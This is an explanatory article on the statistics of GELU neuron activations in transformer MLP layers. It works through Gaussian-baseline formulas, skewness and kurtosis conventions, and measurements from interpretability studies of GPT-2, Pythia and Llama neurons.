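# The Statistics of GELU Neuron Activations in Transformer MLP Layers

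## What is a GELU neuron, and which of its numbers are measured?

A transformer is a neural network that processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and images as a sequence of patches. It alternates attention layers, which move information between tokens, with multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token separately. An MLP layer contains hundreds or thousands of hidden units, called neurons. Each neuron computes one number from the layer's input and applies a fixed function to it. In BERT, GPT-2, Pythia and most vision transformers, that function is the Gaussian Error Linear Unit (GELU), and a neuron that uses it is called a GELU neuron.

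Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer trained networks, record the outputs of GELU neurons over large samples of text. Some of their theory assumes the rectified linear unit (ReLU), an older and simpler function that outputs exactly zero for every negative input. GELU gives small negative outputs instead. How well the theory applies to GELU neurons therefore depends on the distribution of their outputs, which has to be measured.

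### One MLP layer, step by step

Each token has a vector, and every layer adds its output to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). A layer reads from the stream through one linear map and writes to it through another.

In GPT-2 Small, the smallest model of a family that OpenAI published in 2019, the stream has 768 dimensions and each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons, four times as many. The model has 12 such layers, hence 36,864 neurons. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, write the layer as a matrix equation. For one neuron and one token it comes to four steps:

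1. The layer takes the token's 768 numbers from the residual stream and normalizes them. Call the result r.
2. The neuron multiplies r entry by entry with its own 768 input weights u, sums the products and adds a bias b. This gives the pre-activation, z = u · r + b.
3. GELU turns the pre-activation into the activation, a = GELU(z).
4. The neuron scales its 768 output weights v by a. The layer sums the scaled vectors of all 3,072 neurons, adds an output bias, and adds the total to the residual stream.

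Training fixes u, b and v, which together contain 1,537 numbers per neuron. Only z and a change from token to token, and these are what people measure. They are easy to confuse because many papers plot z, the value before the nonlinearity, and label it "activations". Gurnee and colleagues, for example, report the skewness and kurtosis of z. They also report how often a neuron is above zero, which is the same for z and a because GELU never changes the sign of its input.

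A negative activation still changes the stream. When a = −0.17, the neuron adds −0.17v, which points the opposite way from its usual contribution. A ReLU neuron with the same pre-activation would add nothing.

### The shape of GELU

GELU is the function x · Φ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. ReLU is max(0, x).

| Input x | Φ(x) | GELU(x) | ReLU(x) |
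|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.0000003 | −0.0000014 | 0 |
| −3 | 0.0013 | −0.0040 | 0 |
| −1.5 | 0.0668 | −0.1002 | 0 |
| −0.75 | 0.2266 | −0.1700 | 0 |
| −0.25 | 0.4013 | −0.1003 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.8413 | 0.8413 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.9987 | 2.9960 | 3 |

As x decreases from zero, GELU's output first falls and then rises back towards zero. The slope of the curve is Φ(x) + x · φ(x), where φ is the standard normal density. *A Structural Interpretation of GELU and Threshold-Transmission Activations* (Rossi, 2026) attributes the dip to the second term, which is negative for negative x and approaches zero in both tails. The slope is zero at x ≈ −0.752, where GELU reaches its lowest value, −0.16997.

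Because of the dip, two different pre-activations can give the same negative activation. Inputs of −1.5 and −0.25 both give about −0.10, although the neuron is fairly firmly off at −1.5 and close to the threshold at −0.25.

For large positive x, GELU approaches the straight line of ReLU. The gap at a positive x is x · Φ(−x), which equals the depth of the dip at −x, so GELU differs from ReLU by the same amount at x and −x, and never by more than 0.17. *Complexity Measures for Neural Networks with General Activation Functions Using Path-based Norms* (2020) proves that the gap at positive x stays below φ(x). At x = 3, this bound is 0.0044 and the actual gap is 0.0040.

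Many programs compute an approximation that avoids the normal distribution:

GELU(x) ≈ 0.5 · x · (1 + tanh[√(2/π) · (x + 0.044715 · x³)])

The exact GELU and its tanh approximation are interchangeable for most purposes, but they differ in the far left tail. At an input of −3, the approximation gives −0.0036 instead of −0.0040, and at −5 it gives about a sixth of the exact value. This could affect counts of very small activations, and not all models use the same form. Gurnee and colleagues list "gelu_new" for their GPT-2 models and "gelu" for Pythia-160M, which are the Hugging Face library's names for the tanh and exact forms, respectively.

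### Where GELU came from

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, wanted to merge the nonlinearity with dropout, a training method that sets randomly chosen activations to zero. They started with a random switch that passes the input x with probability Φ(x) and otherwise outputs zero, so it nearly always passes large inputs and almost never passes very negative ones. The switch's average output is x · Φ(x), and GELU outputs this average instead of switching at random. This explains the negative dip, since an input of −0.75 passes 23% of the time, giving an average output of −0.17. Rossi derives the same formula from a gate whose threshold is a normal random variable, with ReLU as the case in which the threshold is always zero.

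Hendrycks and Gimpel wrote that they chose the normal distribution because neuron inputs, or pre-activations, tend to follow it, especially with batch normalization. One can check this claim in trained transformers.

"Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)" reports slightly lower error with GELU than with ReLU. On the CIFAR-10 image set, the median error was 7.89% with GELU and 8.16% with ReLU, and on CIFAR-100 it was 20.74% and 21.77%. It was 29.3% and 29.5% for phone recognition in speech, and 12.57% and 12.67% for part-of-speech tagging of tweets. None of these networks was a transformer, because that architecture was not introduced until 2017.

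GELU nevertheless became widely used in transformers. *Fast Neural Kernel Embeddings for General Activations* (2022) lists BERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa and GPT among the language models that use it, and *A Flexible Template for Edge Generative AI with High-Accuracy Accelerated Softmax & GELU* (2024) adds the Vision Transformer. These models have plain MLPs, with one input weight vector per neuron. Many newer models have gated MLPs, in which the hidden value is the product of a nonlinear gate and a second linear projection. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) studies two of them, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2. Gemma-2 uses GELU in its gate, while Llama-3.1 uses SiLU, a similar function that has the logistic function in place of Φ(x).

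### Why measure single neurons?

A layer's 3,072 activations form a vector, and one could describe it along any set of 3,072 perpendicular axes. The neuron axes are special because GELU acts on each neuron separately.

GELU acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the axes before applying it and rotating back afterward generally changes the result. For example, if two neurons have pre-activations 1 and −1, GELU turns them into 0.84 and −0.16. If the axes are first rotated by 45 degrees, the same point has coordinates 1.41 and 0, and applying GELU there and rotating back gives 0.92 and −0.92. Layers read from and write to the residual stream through linear maps, so one can rotate that whole space and adjust the neighbouring weight matrices to match without changing the model's behaviour. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, describe this difference by saying that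 MLP activations have a "privileged basis" and the residual stream does not.

A privileged basis makes it plausible, but not certain, that a neuron represents something recognizable. Elhage and colleagues find many neurons that respond to several unrelated things, and they suspect the cause is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that recur when the same architecture is trained from different random seeds. They correlated activations over 100 million tokens and subtracted the correlation that a random rotation of the neurons would give. In a medium-sized GPT-2 model, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons had an excess correlation above 0.5, which they take as evidence that single neurons are not the right unit for studying most behaviours. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report a result more favourable to neurons in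 *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They find that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis for tracing a model's computation as sparse autoencoders, which rebuild activations from a few active units of a larger learned dictionary.

A neuron's output has a distribution whether or not the neuron has a clear meaning, so the outcome of this dispute does not affect the activation statistics. The privileged basis gives a reason to compute that distribution along the neuron axes, where the nonlinearity acts, instead of along an arbitrary rotation of them.

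### Skewness and kurtosis

Papers on this topic often report two summary numbers. Both are computed after standardizing the values, which means subtracting the mean μ and dividing by the standard deviation σ.

Skewness is the average of ((a − μ)/σ)³. It is zero for any symmetric distribution and positive when the right tail is longer. Excess kurtosis is the average of ((a − μ)/σ)⁴, minus 3. It is zero for a Gaussian and large when rare values lie very far from the mean. A neuron that outputs 1 on one token in a hundred and 0 on all others has a skewness of 9.8 and an excess kurtosis of 95. If it outputs 1 on half the tokens, its skewness is 0 and its excess kurtosis is −2. Because kurtosis uses the fourth power, a handful of extreme tokens can dominate the average, and two text samples may give quite different values for the same neuron.

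Not every paper subtracts 3 when computing kurtosis. Gurnee and colleagues don't, so a Gaussian neuron in their paper has a kurtosis of about 3. Neither do Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. The LessWrong post *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* uses their method but reports excess kurtosis, which puts the Gaussian at 0. So a reported kurtosis of 3 can mean Gaussian tails or much heavier ones, depending on the convention. The data can differ too, since Avrahamy and colleagues compute kurtosis from a neuron's weights, projected onto the model's vocabulary, rather than from its activations.

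### Over tokens, over neurons, or over everything

Activations form a table with one row per neuron and one column per token. A per-neuron statistic summarizes one row, a per-token statistic summarizes one column (all neurons of the layer at one token), and a pooled statistic summarizes all the entries together. In the invented example below, the skewness is negative per neuron, positive per token and zero when pooled.

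| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Skewness over tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.71 |
| Neuron B | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.71 |
| Neuron C | 1 | 2 | 2 | −0.71 |
| Skewness over neurons | +0.71 | +0.71 | +0.71 | Pooled: 0 |

Each neuron has a low value on one of the three tokens, so each row has a longer left tail. Neuron C has a higher value than the other two neurons at every token, so each column has a longer right tail. Pooling all nine numbers cancels the two asymmetries.

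Studies use all of these directions. The skewness and kurtosis in Gurnee and colleagues are per-neuron statistics. Elhage and colleagues compute the kurtosis of the entries in each token's residual stream vector and average it over many tokens, which makes it a per-token statistic. A histogram of all the activations in a layer pools neurons and tokens. It could have a heavy tail because, for example, each neuron fires strongly on rare tokens, or because a few neurons have large activations on every token. Distinguishing these cases requires examining the rows and columns separately.

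### The two assumptions

People who reason from ReLU networks tend to assume that activations are never negative and that most of them are exactly zero at any given token. In a ReLU layer, the first is always true, and the second is true whenever most pre-activations are negative.

GELU breaks both assumptions by definition. Ignoring the rounding of very small numbers, its output is negative for every negative pre-activation and zero only when the pre-activation is exactly zero. The open question is how large an error results from treating a GELU layer as if the assumptions held.

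Replacing a neuron's negative activation with zero changes it by at most 0.17, but these small errors can add up across a layer. If all 3,072 neurons in a GPT-2 Small layer were at GELU's minimum, setting them to zero would move the activation vector by 0.17 × √3072 ≈ 9.4, as much as setting a single activation of 9.4 to zero. The error in a real layer depends on where its pre-activations fall.

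## What would the activations look like if the pre-activations were Gaussian?

A neuron's activation a is a fixed function of its pre-activation z, so the distribution of z determines the distribution of a. A Gaussian is the simplest distribution to try for z. If z is Gaussian, one can calculate how many activations are negative, how many lie close to zero and how heavy the tail is without running a model. Some features of the activations that look like products of training follow from the shape of GELU and the position of the Gaussian.

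Interpretability researchers also use the Gaussian as a working assumption. In *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, Belrose and Rigg (2025) wanted to approximate an MLP by a polynomial while assuming as little as possible about its data. They fix only the mean and covariance of the layer's inputs and use the highest-entropy distribution that has them, which is a Gaussian. Each pre-activation is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a bias, so it is Gaussian too.

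### The mean activation

Write N(m, s) for a Gaussian with mean m and variance s, and E[·] for an average over it. Take m = 0 first. The mean activation is E[z · Φ(z)], and Stein's lemma, a standard result about Gaussian variables, gives it in three steps:

1. For z from N(0, s) and a smooth function f that does not grow too fast, the lemma is E[z · f(z)] = s · E[f′(z)].
2. Set f = Φ. The derivative of Φ is the standard normal density φ, so E[a] = s · E[φ(z)].
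3. E[φ(z)] equals the density at zero of the difference between z and an independent standard normal variable. That difference has variance 1 + s, so its density at zero is 1/√(2π(1 + s)).

The result is

E[a] = s / √(2π(1 + s))

For s = 1, the mean GELU activation is 0.282. The mean for ReLU is √(s/2π), or 0.399 at s = 1. *Transformers Get Stable* (Kedia, Zaidi and colleagues, 2024) derives the formulas for both means by direct integration, as part of a method for choosing the initial weights of very deep transformers.

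The ratio of GELU's mean to ReLU's is √(s/(1 + s)), which depends only on the spread of z. GELU's mean is half of ReLU's at s = 1/3, 71% of it at s = 1 and 95% at s = 9. A neuron with widely spread pre-activations therefore behaves much like a ReLU neuron. Kuang and Lin (2026), in *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks*, obtain ReLU's formulas as a limit of GELU's, using the fact that GELU(λx)/λ approaches ReLU(x) as λ grows. When z stays close to zero, GELU is approximately z/2 + φ(0) · z², as Rossi notes. Over a narrow enough range it is almost a straight line with slope one half, so the neuron hardly rectifies its input.

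When the mean m is not zero, Stein's lemma gains a term: E[z · f(z)] = m · E[f(z)] + s · E[f′(z)]. The same choice of f then gives

E[a] = m · Φ(c) + (s/√(1 + s)) · φ(c), with c = m/√(1 + s)

*An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks* (2024) presents this formula as new and derives it with Fourier transforms. Kuang and Lin contribute the covariance between the activations of two correlated neurons, for which they too use Stein's lemma.

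### The spread of the activations

To compute the standard deviation, we also need the second moment, E[a²] = E[z² · Φ(z)²]. For s = 1, we apply the lemma again, this time to f(z) = z · Φ(z)². Its derivative is Φ(z)² + 2z · Φ(z) · φ(z), so we need the averages of both terms.

The first is E[Φ(z)²]. Because z is standard normal, Φ(z) is uniform between 0 and 1, so its average square is 1/3.

The second term is 2 · E[z · Φ(z) · φ(z)]. Writing the expectation as an integral adds another factor of φ(z), and φ(z)² is 1/(2√π) times the density of N(0, 1/2). The remaining integral is GELU's mean under N(0, 1/2), which is (1/2)/√(3π) by the formula above. Multiplying by 2 · 1/(2√π) gives 1/(2π√3).

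E[a²] = 1/3 + 1/(2π√3) ≈ 0.425

Subtracting the squared mean, 0.080, leaves a variance of 0.346 and a standard deviation of 0.588. ReLU's standard deviation for the same input is 0.584, so the two functions are hard to tell apart by standard deviation alone.

For a general variance s and zero mean, Kedia and colleagues give

E[a²] = s/4 + (s/2π) · [arcsin(s/(1 + s)) + 2s/((1 + s) · √(1 + 2s))]

which reduces to the expression above at s = 1. They compared their formulas for transformer components with simulations on real and synthetic data. Apart from the gradient variance of one attention component, the errors were below 10% even at the 99th percentile.

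### Two neurons

Lowering a neuron's bias b by 2 shifts its pre-activations from N(0, 1) to N(−2, 1). The mean pre-activation is b plus the dot product of the neuron's input weights with the average input, so a change in the weights or the average input could produce the same shift, but changing b is the easiest way.

| | GELU, N(0, 1) | ReLU, N(0, 1) | GELU, N(−2, 1) | ReLU, N(−2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
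| Positive | 50% | 50% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Exactly zero | 0% | 50% | 0% | 97.7% |
| Below −0.1 | 34% | 0% | 27% | 0% |
| Within 0.1 of zero | 23% | 54% | 72% | 98% |
| Within 0.01 of zero | 2% | 50% | 25% | 98% |
| Mean | 0.282 | 0.399 | −0.054 | 0.008 |
| Standard deviation | 0.588 | 0.584 | 0.088 | 0.075 |
| Skewness | 1.8 | 1.6 | 5.9 | 12.3 |
| Excess kurtosis | 3.1 | 2.4 | 82 | 189 |

An activation falls below −0.1 when the pre-activation lies between about −1.50 and −0.25. For N(0, 1), this interval lies just to the left of the peak and contains about a third of the probability. For N(−2, 1), most of the probability lies further left, where GELU is close to zero, but the interval still contains 27%.

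A GELU neuron with N(0, 1) pre-activations is not sparse in any ordinary sense. Half its activations are negative, and most of those are closer to GELU's minimum than to zero. A ReLU neuron with the same input would output exactly zero on half the tokens. Lowering the mean to −2 makes the GELU neuron look sparse, with 72% of its activations within 0.1 of zero.

At this threshold, shifting the mean of the pre-activations matters more than changing the activation function. Moving the mean from 0 to −2 raises the near-zero share by about 48 percentage points for GELU and 44 for ReLU, while replacing GELU with ReLU at a fixed mean raises it by 26 to 31 points. With a cutoff of 0.01, the function matters more. The same shift in the mean adds only 23 points for GELU, while replacing GELU with ReLU adds 48 points at a mean of 0 and 73 at a mean of −2. Judging whether a GELU layer is sparse enough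 to treat as a ReLU layer therefore requires first deciding how small an activation must be to count as off.

Neurons in a real layer have many different means, so a share computed over the whole layer may not describe any single neuron. If half of a layer's neurons had pre-activations distributed as N(0, 1) and half as N(−2, 1), about 48% of all the layer's activations would lie within 0.1 of zero, although neither kind of neuron would have a share near 48%.

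### A negative mean and a reversed slope

The GELU neuron with N(−2, 1) pre-activations has a negative mean activation because its positive activations are too rare to outweigh the small negative ones. On average, it therefore adds a small negative multiple of its output weight vector to the residual stream. The ReLU neuron with the same pre-activations has a small positive mean.

Under N(−2, 1), GELU and ReLU also differ in the sign of their average response to small changes in the input. Belrose and Rigg compute the straight line that best approximates a network's output, which requires the average slope of the nonlinearity. GELU's slope is Φ(z) + z · φ(z). Under N(0, 1), the second term averages to zero by symmetry, so the average slope is 0.5, the same as ReLU's. Under N(−2, 1), Φ(z) averages 0.079 and z · φ(z) averages −0.104, so GELU's average slope is −0.025, while ReLU's is +0.023.

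The best linear fit to this GELU neuron has a negative slope, because the pre-activation is usually to the left of GELU's minimum, where GELU is decreasing. The fit is poor, explaining about 8% of the variance of the activation, compared with 72% at N(0, 1). Still, a linear approximation fitted to ordinary tokens can give a mostly inactive GELU neuron a negative slope, even though its slope is positive when it fires strongly.

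### Heavy tails without heavy-tailed inputs

The pre-activations in all four columns are exactly Gaussian, but the activations of the GELU neuron with pre-activations drawn from N(−2, 1) have an excess kurtosis of about 82. Most of its outputs lie between −0.17 and 0. On the 2.3% of tokens where z is positive, the output can exceed 1, which is more than ten standard deviations from the mean, and these tokens contribute most of the fourth central moment used to compute kurtosis.

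A high kurtosis of a is therefore weak evidence that z has unusual tails. To check, one has to measure z directly or compare a with the activations that a Gaussian with the same mean and variance as z would produce.

ReLU's kurtosis is even higher in this case, at 189. ReLU outputs exactly zero for every inactive token, whereas GELU's negative outputs vary, which increases the standard deviation by which the large activations are divided. When the pre-activations follow N(0, 1), GELU has the higher kurtosis, at 3.1 compared with 2.4 for ReLU. GELU's negative outputs can therefore raise or lower the kurtosis, depending on the distribution of the neuron's pre-activations.

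### An untrained network

An untrained transformer is good for testing the calculation because its weights are random draws from a known distribution. In *Sliding Networks*, Zhou and Bordelon (2026) recorded the values inside a GPT-2-style model before and during training. The model has the dimensions of GPT-2 Small but no biases, and it normalizes each token's vector by dividing it by the root mean square of its entries.

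Each entry of a weight matrix with d inputs is drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√(3d). After normalization, the squares of the 768 entries in a token's vector add up to 768. A neuron's pre-activation is the sum of these entries, each multiplied by a random weight, so its variance is 768 · 1/(3 · 768) = 1/3 and its standard deviation is 0.577. For a fixed token, the 3,072 pre-activations are therefore independent draws from N(0, 1/3). This result is exact for any text, because all the randomness comes from the weights.

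If the pre-activations follow N(0, 1/3), half the activations are negative, about 33% lie below −0.1, and 29% lie within 0.1 of zero. The mean activation is 0.115. Numerical integration gives a skewness of 1.68 and an excess kurtosis of 3.18.

Zhou and Bordelon measured both statistics across the neurons of the first block, for eight texts at two token positions each. These are per-token statistics, and the medians over the 16 cases come close to the predictions:

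| First block, before training | Skewness, predicted | Skewness, measured | Excess kurtosis, predicted | Excess kurtosis, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-activations | 0 | −0.02 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Activations | 1.68 | 1.67 | 3.18 | 3.09 |
| MLP layer's output | 0 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.00 |

The gap of 0.09 in the kurtosis of the activations is not a concern, because the kurtosis of a single sample of 3,072 values from this distribution would typically differ from the true kurtosis by around 0.5.

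The layer's output, shown in the last row, is Gaussian even though it is a sum of strongly skewed activations. Each output coordinate uses its own independently drawn Gaussian weights, and for a fixed token, a sum weighted this way is Gaussian however skewed the activations are. GELU's asymmetry therefore can't be detected from what the layer writes to the residual stream alone.

The usual GPT-2 initialization, which Zhou and Bordelon used to train other models, starts from nearly the same place. It gives ordinary weights a standard deviation of 0.02 at any width, so with 768 normalized inputs the pre-activations have a standard deviation of 0.02 · √768 ≈ 0.55. At a width of 1,600 this would rise to 0.8, so a wider model begins with more spread-out pre-activations and a GELU that acts somewhat more like ReLU.

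The agreement at initialization confirms the Gaussian baseline across neurons at one token, but not for a single neuron across tokens. A single neuron's weights are fixed and only the text varies, so the shape of the distribution of z depends on the data. If the normalized vectors have a nonzero average over tokens, each neuron also has its own mean pre-activation, even in a model without biases. Some neurons could then have mostly negative pre-activations, and others mostly positive ones, before training begins.

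One part of the Gaussian theory can also hold after training while another fails. In a 48-layer model trained for 100,000 steps, Kedia and colleagues found that the variance of the residual stream still grew linearly with depth, as their formulas predict. But a distribution's variance does not determine its shape. In Zhou and Bordelon's model, the pre-activations of the first block were strongly non-Gaussian after 4,500 updates.

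## How far do real pre-activations depart from a Gaussian?

The argument that pre-activations are Gaussian in an untrained network no longer holds after training, because training makes the weights depend on the text. The central limit theorem still gives a weaker reason to expect a roughly Gaussian distribution. Each pre-activation in GPT-2 Small is a sum of 768 products plus a bias, and such a sum is close to Gaussian if it consists of many small terms that vary more or less independently. But if a neuron's weights match a pattern in the input, many of the terms rise together whenever the pattern occurs, and the pre-activation can be far higher than would be likely under a Gaussian.

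For most neurons in trained models, the distribution of a single neuron's pre-activations over many tokens seems to be close to a Gaussian, but for a small minority it is very far from one. The distribution across all the neurons of a layer at a single token can look quite different.

### Single neurons over 100 million tokens

Gurnee and colleagues computed the mean, skewness and kurtosis of z for every neuron in GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Medium and Pythia-160M, which has as many layers and neurons as GPT-2 Small. The GPT-2 models were replications that other researchers had trained from five random seeds on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The test text was 100 million tokens from the Pile, the mixed collection of text used to train Pythia.

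Most neurons had a skewness of about 0 and a kurtosis of about 3, as a Gaussian does. The exceptions were concentrated among the neurons that recur across training seeds. To measure recurrence, Gurnee and colleagues took each neuron of one model through four steps:

1. Correlate its activations with those of every neuron in a second model, over the same tokens, and keep the highest correlation.
2. Do the same with three more models and average the four maxima.
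3. Repeat both steps after multiplying each layer's activations in the other models by a random matrix, which roughly rotates the neuron axes.
4. Subtract the second average from the first. The difference is the neuron's excess correlation.

The third step is needed because the best match among tens of thousands of candidates will be fairly good even by chance. Gurnee and colleagues count a neuron as universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5, a cutoff they admit has no principled basis. It selects 4.16% of the neurons in GPT-2 Small and about 1.25% in each of the other two models. A universal neuron's best match was usually about as good in one seed as in another. The highest and lowest of its four correlations differed by 0.105 on average.

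Compared with other neurons in the same layer, universal neurons typically have large weights, a large negative bias, a very negative mean pre-activation, and high skewness and kurtosis. Gurnee and colleagues fold a constant from the preceding normalization step into the bias, which leaves z unchanged. They compare neurons by their percentile within a layer so that they can combine layers and models. A neuron at a high percentile for kurtosis has a high value for its layer, but that value could be 5 or 50.

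They would expect this shape from a neuron with a single meaning. If a neuron detects one particular word, z is usually negative, because most tokens don't contain that word, and it jumps when the word appears. A neuron that combines many unrelated influences, none of them dominant, is closer to the conditions of the central limit theorem, so its pre-activations should look more Gaussian.

The shape of the distribution alone can't show that a neuron has a single meaning. A neuron that responds to one word that makes up 1% of the text can have exactly the same distribution of z as one that responds to ten unrelated words that make up 0.1% each. So Gurnee and colleagues also inspected many universal neurons by hand and ran several hundred automated tests. Each test labels every token by whether it has some property, such as containing a digit, and measures how much of the activation's variance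 the label explains. The most common type of universal neuron responds to a single word or part of a word, and most of these are in the first two layers. Others respond to the previous token, the position in the text, a grammatical form or a topic. For 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet, at least one universal neuron responds most strongly to that letter.

These results support the interpretation for many universal neurons, but Gurnee and colleagues also found groups of neurons in the same model that seem to respond to the same thing. One of the two explanations they consider best supported is that these neurons all respond to one common feature, while each also responds to its own set of rarer features. Such a neuron would recur across seeds and have a long right tail but still have several meanings.

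The test for recurrence also favours neurons with long tails. Suppose two neurons from different models have pre-activations that follow N(−2, 1) on 99% of tokens and N(6, 1) on the remaining 1%, with the same 1% for both, and are otherwise independent. Their pre-activations have a correlation of only 0.39. After GELU, the correlation is 0.95, because GELU maps most of the negative values into a narrow band and leaves the large positive ones almost unchanged. Gurnee and colleagues correlated activations, so similar activations on a few tokens can be enough for a neuron to count as universal. Neurons with Gaussian pre-activations centred near zero need similar activations on much more of the text. Some of the association between recurrence and kurtosis may therefore come from the way recurrence was defined.

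Excluding special tokens could also affect the tails. Gurnee and colleagues found 105 neurons that respond to the token marking the beginning of a text, but they excluded that token, along with padding and line breaks, when computing correlations. If they also excluded it when computing the moments, their kurtosis values for those neurons are lower than they would be with the token included.

### A distance from the Gaussian

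Skewness and kurtosis each measure one feature of a distribution's shape and can miss others, such as two humps of equal size. Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) compare the whole distribution with a Gaussian in *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*. They record a neuron's pre-activations on the test set of WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation. Then they compute the Wasserstein distance from the result to a standard normal distribution.

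For a single variable, we can compute the simplest version of this distance by sorting the standardized values, pairing each with the value of the same rank in an equally large sample from a standard normal distribution, and averaging the absolute differences. The distance is zero for a perfect Gaussian and grows with how much probability has to move and how far.

Consider a neuron whose pre-activation has a standard normal distribution on most tokens and is 8 units higher on the rest:

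| Share of tokens with the higher value | Skewness | Excess kurtosis | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.4 | 14 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 | −1.8 | 0.36 |

Kurtosis is higher when a neuron's pre-activation jumps rarely, whereas the Wasserstein distance from a Gaussian is greater when the jump is common, because more of the probability mass must move to match the Gaussian. A neuron whose pre-activation distribution has two equal humps could therefore rank near the top of a layer by Wasserstein distance and near the bottom by kurtosis.

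In real models, too, Wasserstein distance and excess kurtosis often pick out different neurons. In each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, Kong and colleagues compared the top 1% of neurons by Wasserstein distance with the top 1% by the absolute value of excess kurtosis. Their overlap figures imply that the two groups shared between 15% and 44% of their members, depending on the layer. For skewness, the range was 39% to 69%. Llama is a gated model that uses SiLU instead of GELU, so the exact percentages may not carry over to GPT-2 or Pythia.

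Kong and colleagues call the neurons with the greatest Wasserstein distance "Wasserstein neurons". They chose this measure because it tracks how far apart a neuron places similar inputs. To measure that property directly, they draw random pairs of tokens, rescale the difference between the two pre-activations and the distance between the two input vectors, divide the first by the second, and average the ratios. Between 80% and 91% of the top 1% of Llama's neurons by this average were also in the top 1% by Wasserstein distance.

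Standardizing z removes its mean and spread, which both affect GELU's output. The earlier example neurons, with pre-activations drawn from N(0, 1) and N(−2, 1), therefore both have a Wasserstein distance of zero, although their activations look very different. The distance can identify neurons for which the Gaussian calculation fails, but it can't show whether a neuron is usually on or off.

### Pythia and OPT

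ReLU outputs zero for every negative pre-activation, so training does not directly shape how those values are distributed. With GELU, differences between negative pre-activations affect the output, so the model could learn to use them.

Kong and colleagues looked for this difference in Pythia 1.4B, which uses GELU, and OPT-1.3B, a ReLU model of similar size. They plotted examples of Wasserstein neurons from the second MLP layer of each. In OPT, most of the distribution forms a roughly Gaussian peak below zero, and the positive tail has some mild extra humps. In Pythia, most of the distribution is centred near zero, and the humps are more pronounced on the negative side.

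This would be expected if GELU lets training shape the negative region, but two models are not enough to isolate the effect of the activation function. Pythia and OPT also differ in their training data and other design choices. The plots show only selected neurons, and the comparison covers only one layer. A better test would train the same architecture twice on the same data, once with each activation function, and compare all the neurons. The shape in Pythia does at least affect how models work, since setting negative pre-activations to zero in small groups of neurons with this shape worsens performance on grammar tests.

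Across the Pythia family, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, the average and maximum distances from a Gaussian in the second MLP layer generally increase with model size. The maximum would probably increase somewhat even if neurons in larger models were no different, because larger layers have more neurons. The average doesn't have this bias, so it is better evidence that neurons in larger models are further from a Gaussian, at least in this layer.

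Kong and colleagues also traced the 1% of neurons with the largest distance from a Gaussian back through training. Their distance rose sharply within the first 25,000 steps, or about 50 billion tokens. By then, the most extreme were already clearly separated from the rest of the layer. These neurons' weights changed more than average early on and then stabilized. Some increase in distance was inevitable because the neurons were selected by their distance at the end of training, but this selection does not explain why the increase was early and rapid.

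### All the neurons at one token

Zhou and Bordelon instead measured one distribution per token, across the 3,072 neurons of a layer. After 4,500 of 6,200 planned updates, or about 2.4 billion tokens, the pre-activations z in the first layer of their GPT-2-style model no longer resembled the Gaussian they started from. In the 16 cases they recorded, the skewness of z ranged from 3.4 to 7.5 and the excess kurtosis from 29 to 79. The tail was therefore heavy before GELU acted on it, and GELU made it heavier, raising the median excess kurtosis from 55 to 138 and the median skewness from 5.5 to 10.9.

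A small number of neurons could account for this. If 18 of the 3,072 had pre-activations about 15 standard deviations above the mean of an otherwise Gaussian layer, the skewness would be 5.5 and the excess kurtosis 53, close to the measured medians. The real tail is probably smoother, but the example shows that a layer can have a very high kurtosis at a token even when more than 99% of its neurons follow a Gaussian.

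The rest of the model was much closer to Gaussian. Over all 12 layers, the median excess kurtosis of the pre-activations was 0.51, and deviations were smaller in the middle layers. A Student's t-distribution with 16 degrees of freedom has about the same kurtosis and is hard to distinguish from a normal curve by eye. Still, a median of 0.51 is more than chance would produce, since the kurtosis of 3,072 independent Gaussian values typically varies by only about 0.09.

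The first layer's extreme values hardly affect the median, because that layer supplies only 16 of the 192 cases, but they alone would add at least 2.4 to the mean. The median of 0.51 therefore describes a typical layer, but judging whether the Gaussian assumption is safe everywhere requires the first layer's figure.

All of these results come from one training run of a model without biases. Zhou and Bordelon trained it with Muon, an optimizer that adjusts each weight matrix as a whole, whereas most published GPT-2 models were trained with variants of Adam, which rescales the update for each weight separately. One run isn't enough to tell how much the first layer's heavy tail depends on the optimizer or the lack of biases.

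### A threshold that assumes a Gaussian

*Spark Transformer* (You, Wu and colleagues, 2025) provides another per-token measurement, as a by-product of reducing the computation a model needs. The aim was for only 8% of the 13,824 neurons in each MLP layer to be active at any token. Sorting the pre-activations to find the largest would be slow, so the model computes their mean and standard deviation over the layer and sets a threshold 1.41 standard deviations above the mean. In a Gaussian distribution, 8% of values lie above that point.

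Random initial weights guarantee that this works at the start of training. You and colleagues report that the Gaussian assumption still held approximately afterwards, and that the share of active neurons stayed close to 8% through 480,000 training steps in a 26-layer model. That share rules out distributions like the layer described above, whose 18 extreme neurons raise the standard deviation and therefore the threshold, leaving only about 2% of values above it. But it would not reveal a mild departure, since a t-distribution with 16 degrees of freedom would have between 7% and 8% of its values above the threshold.

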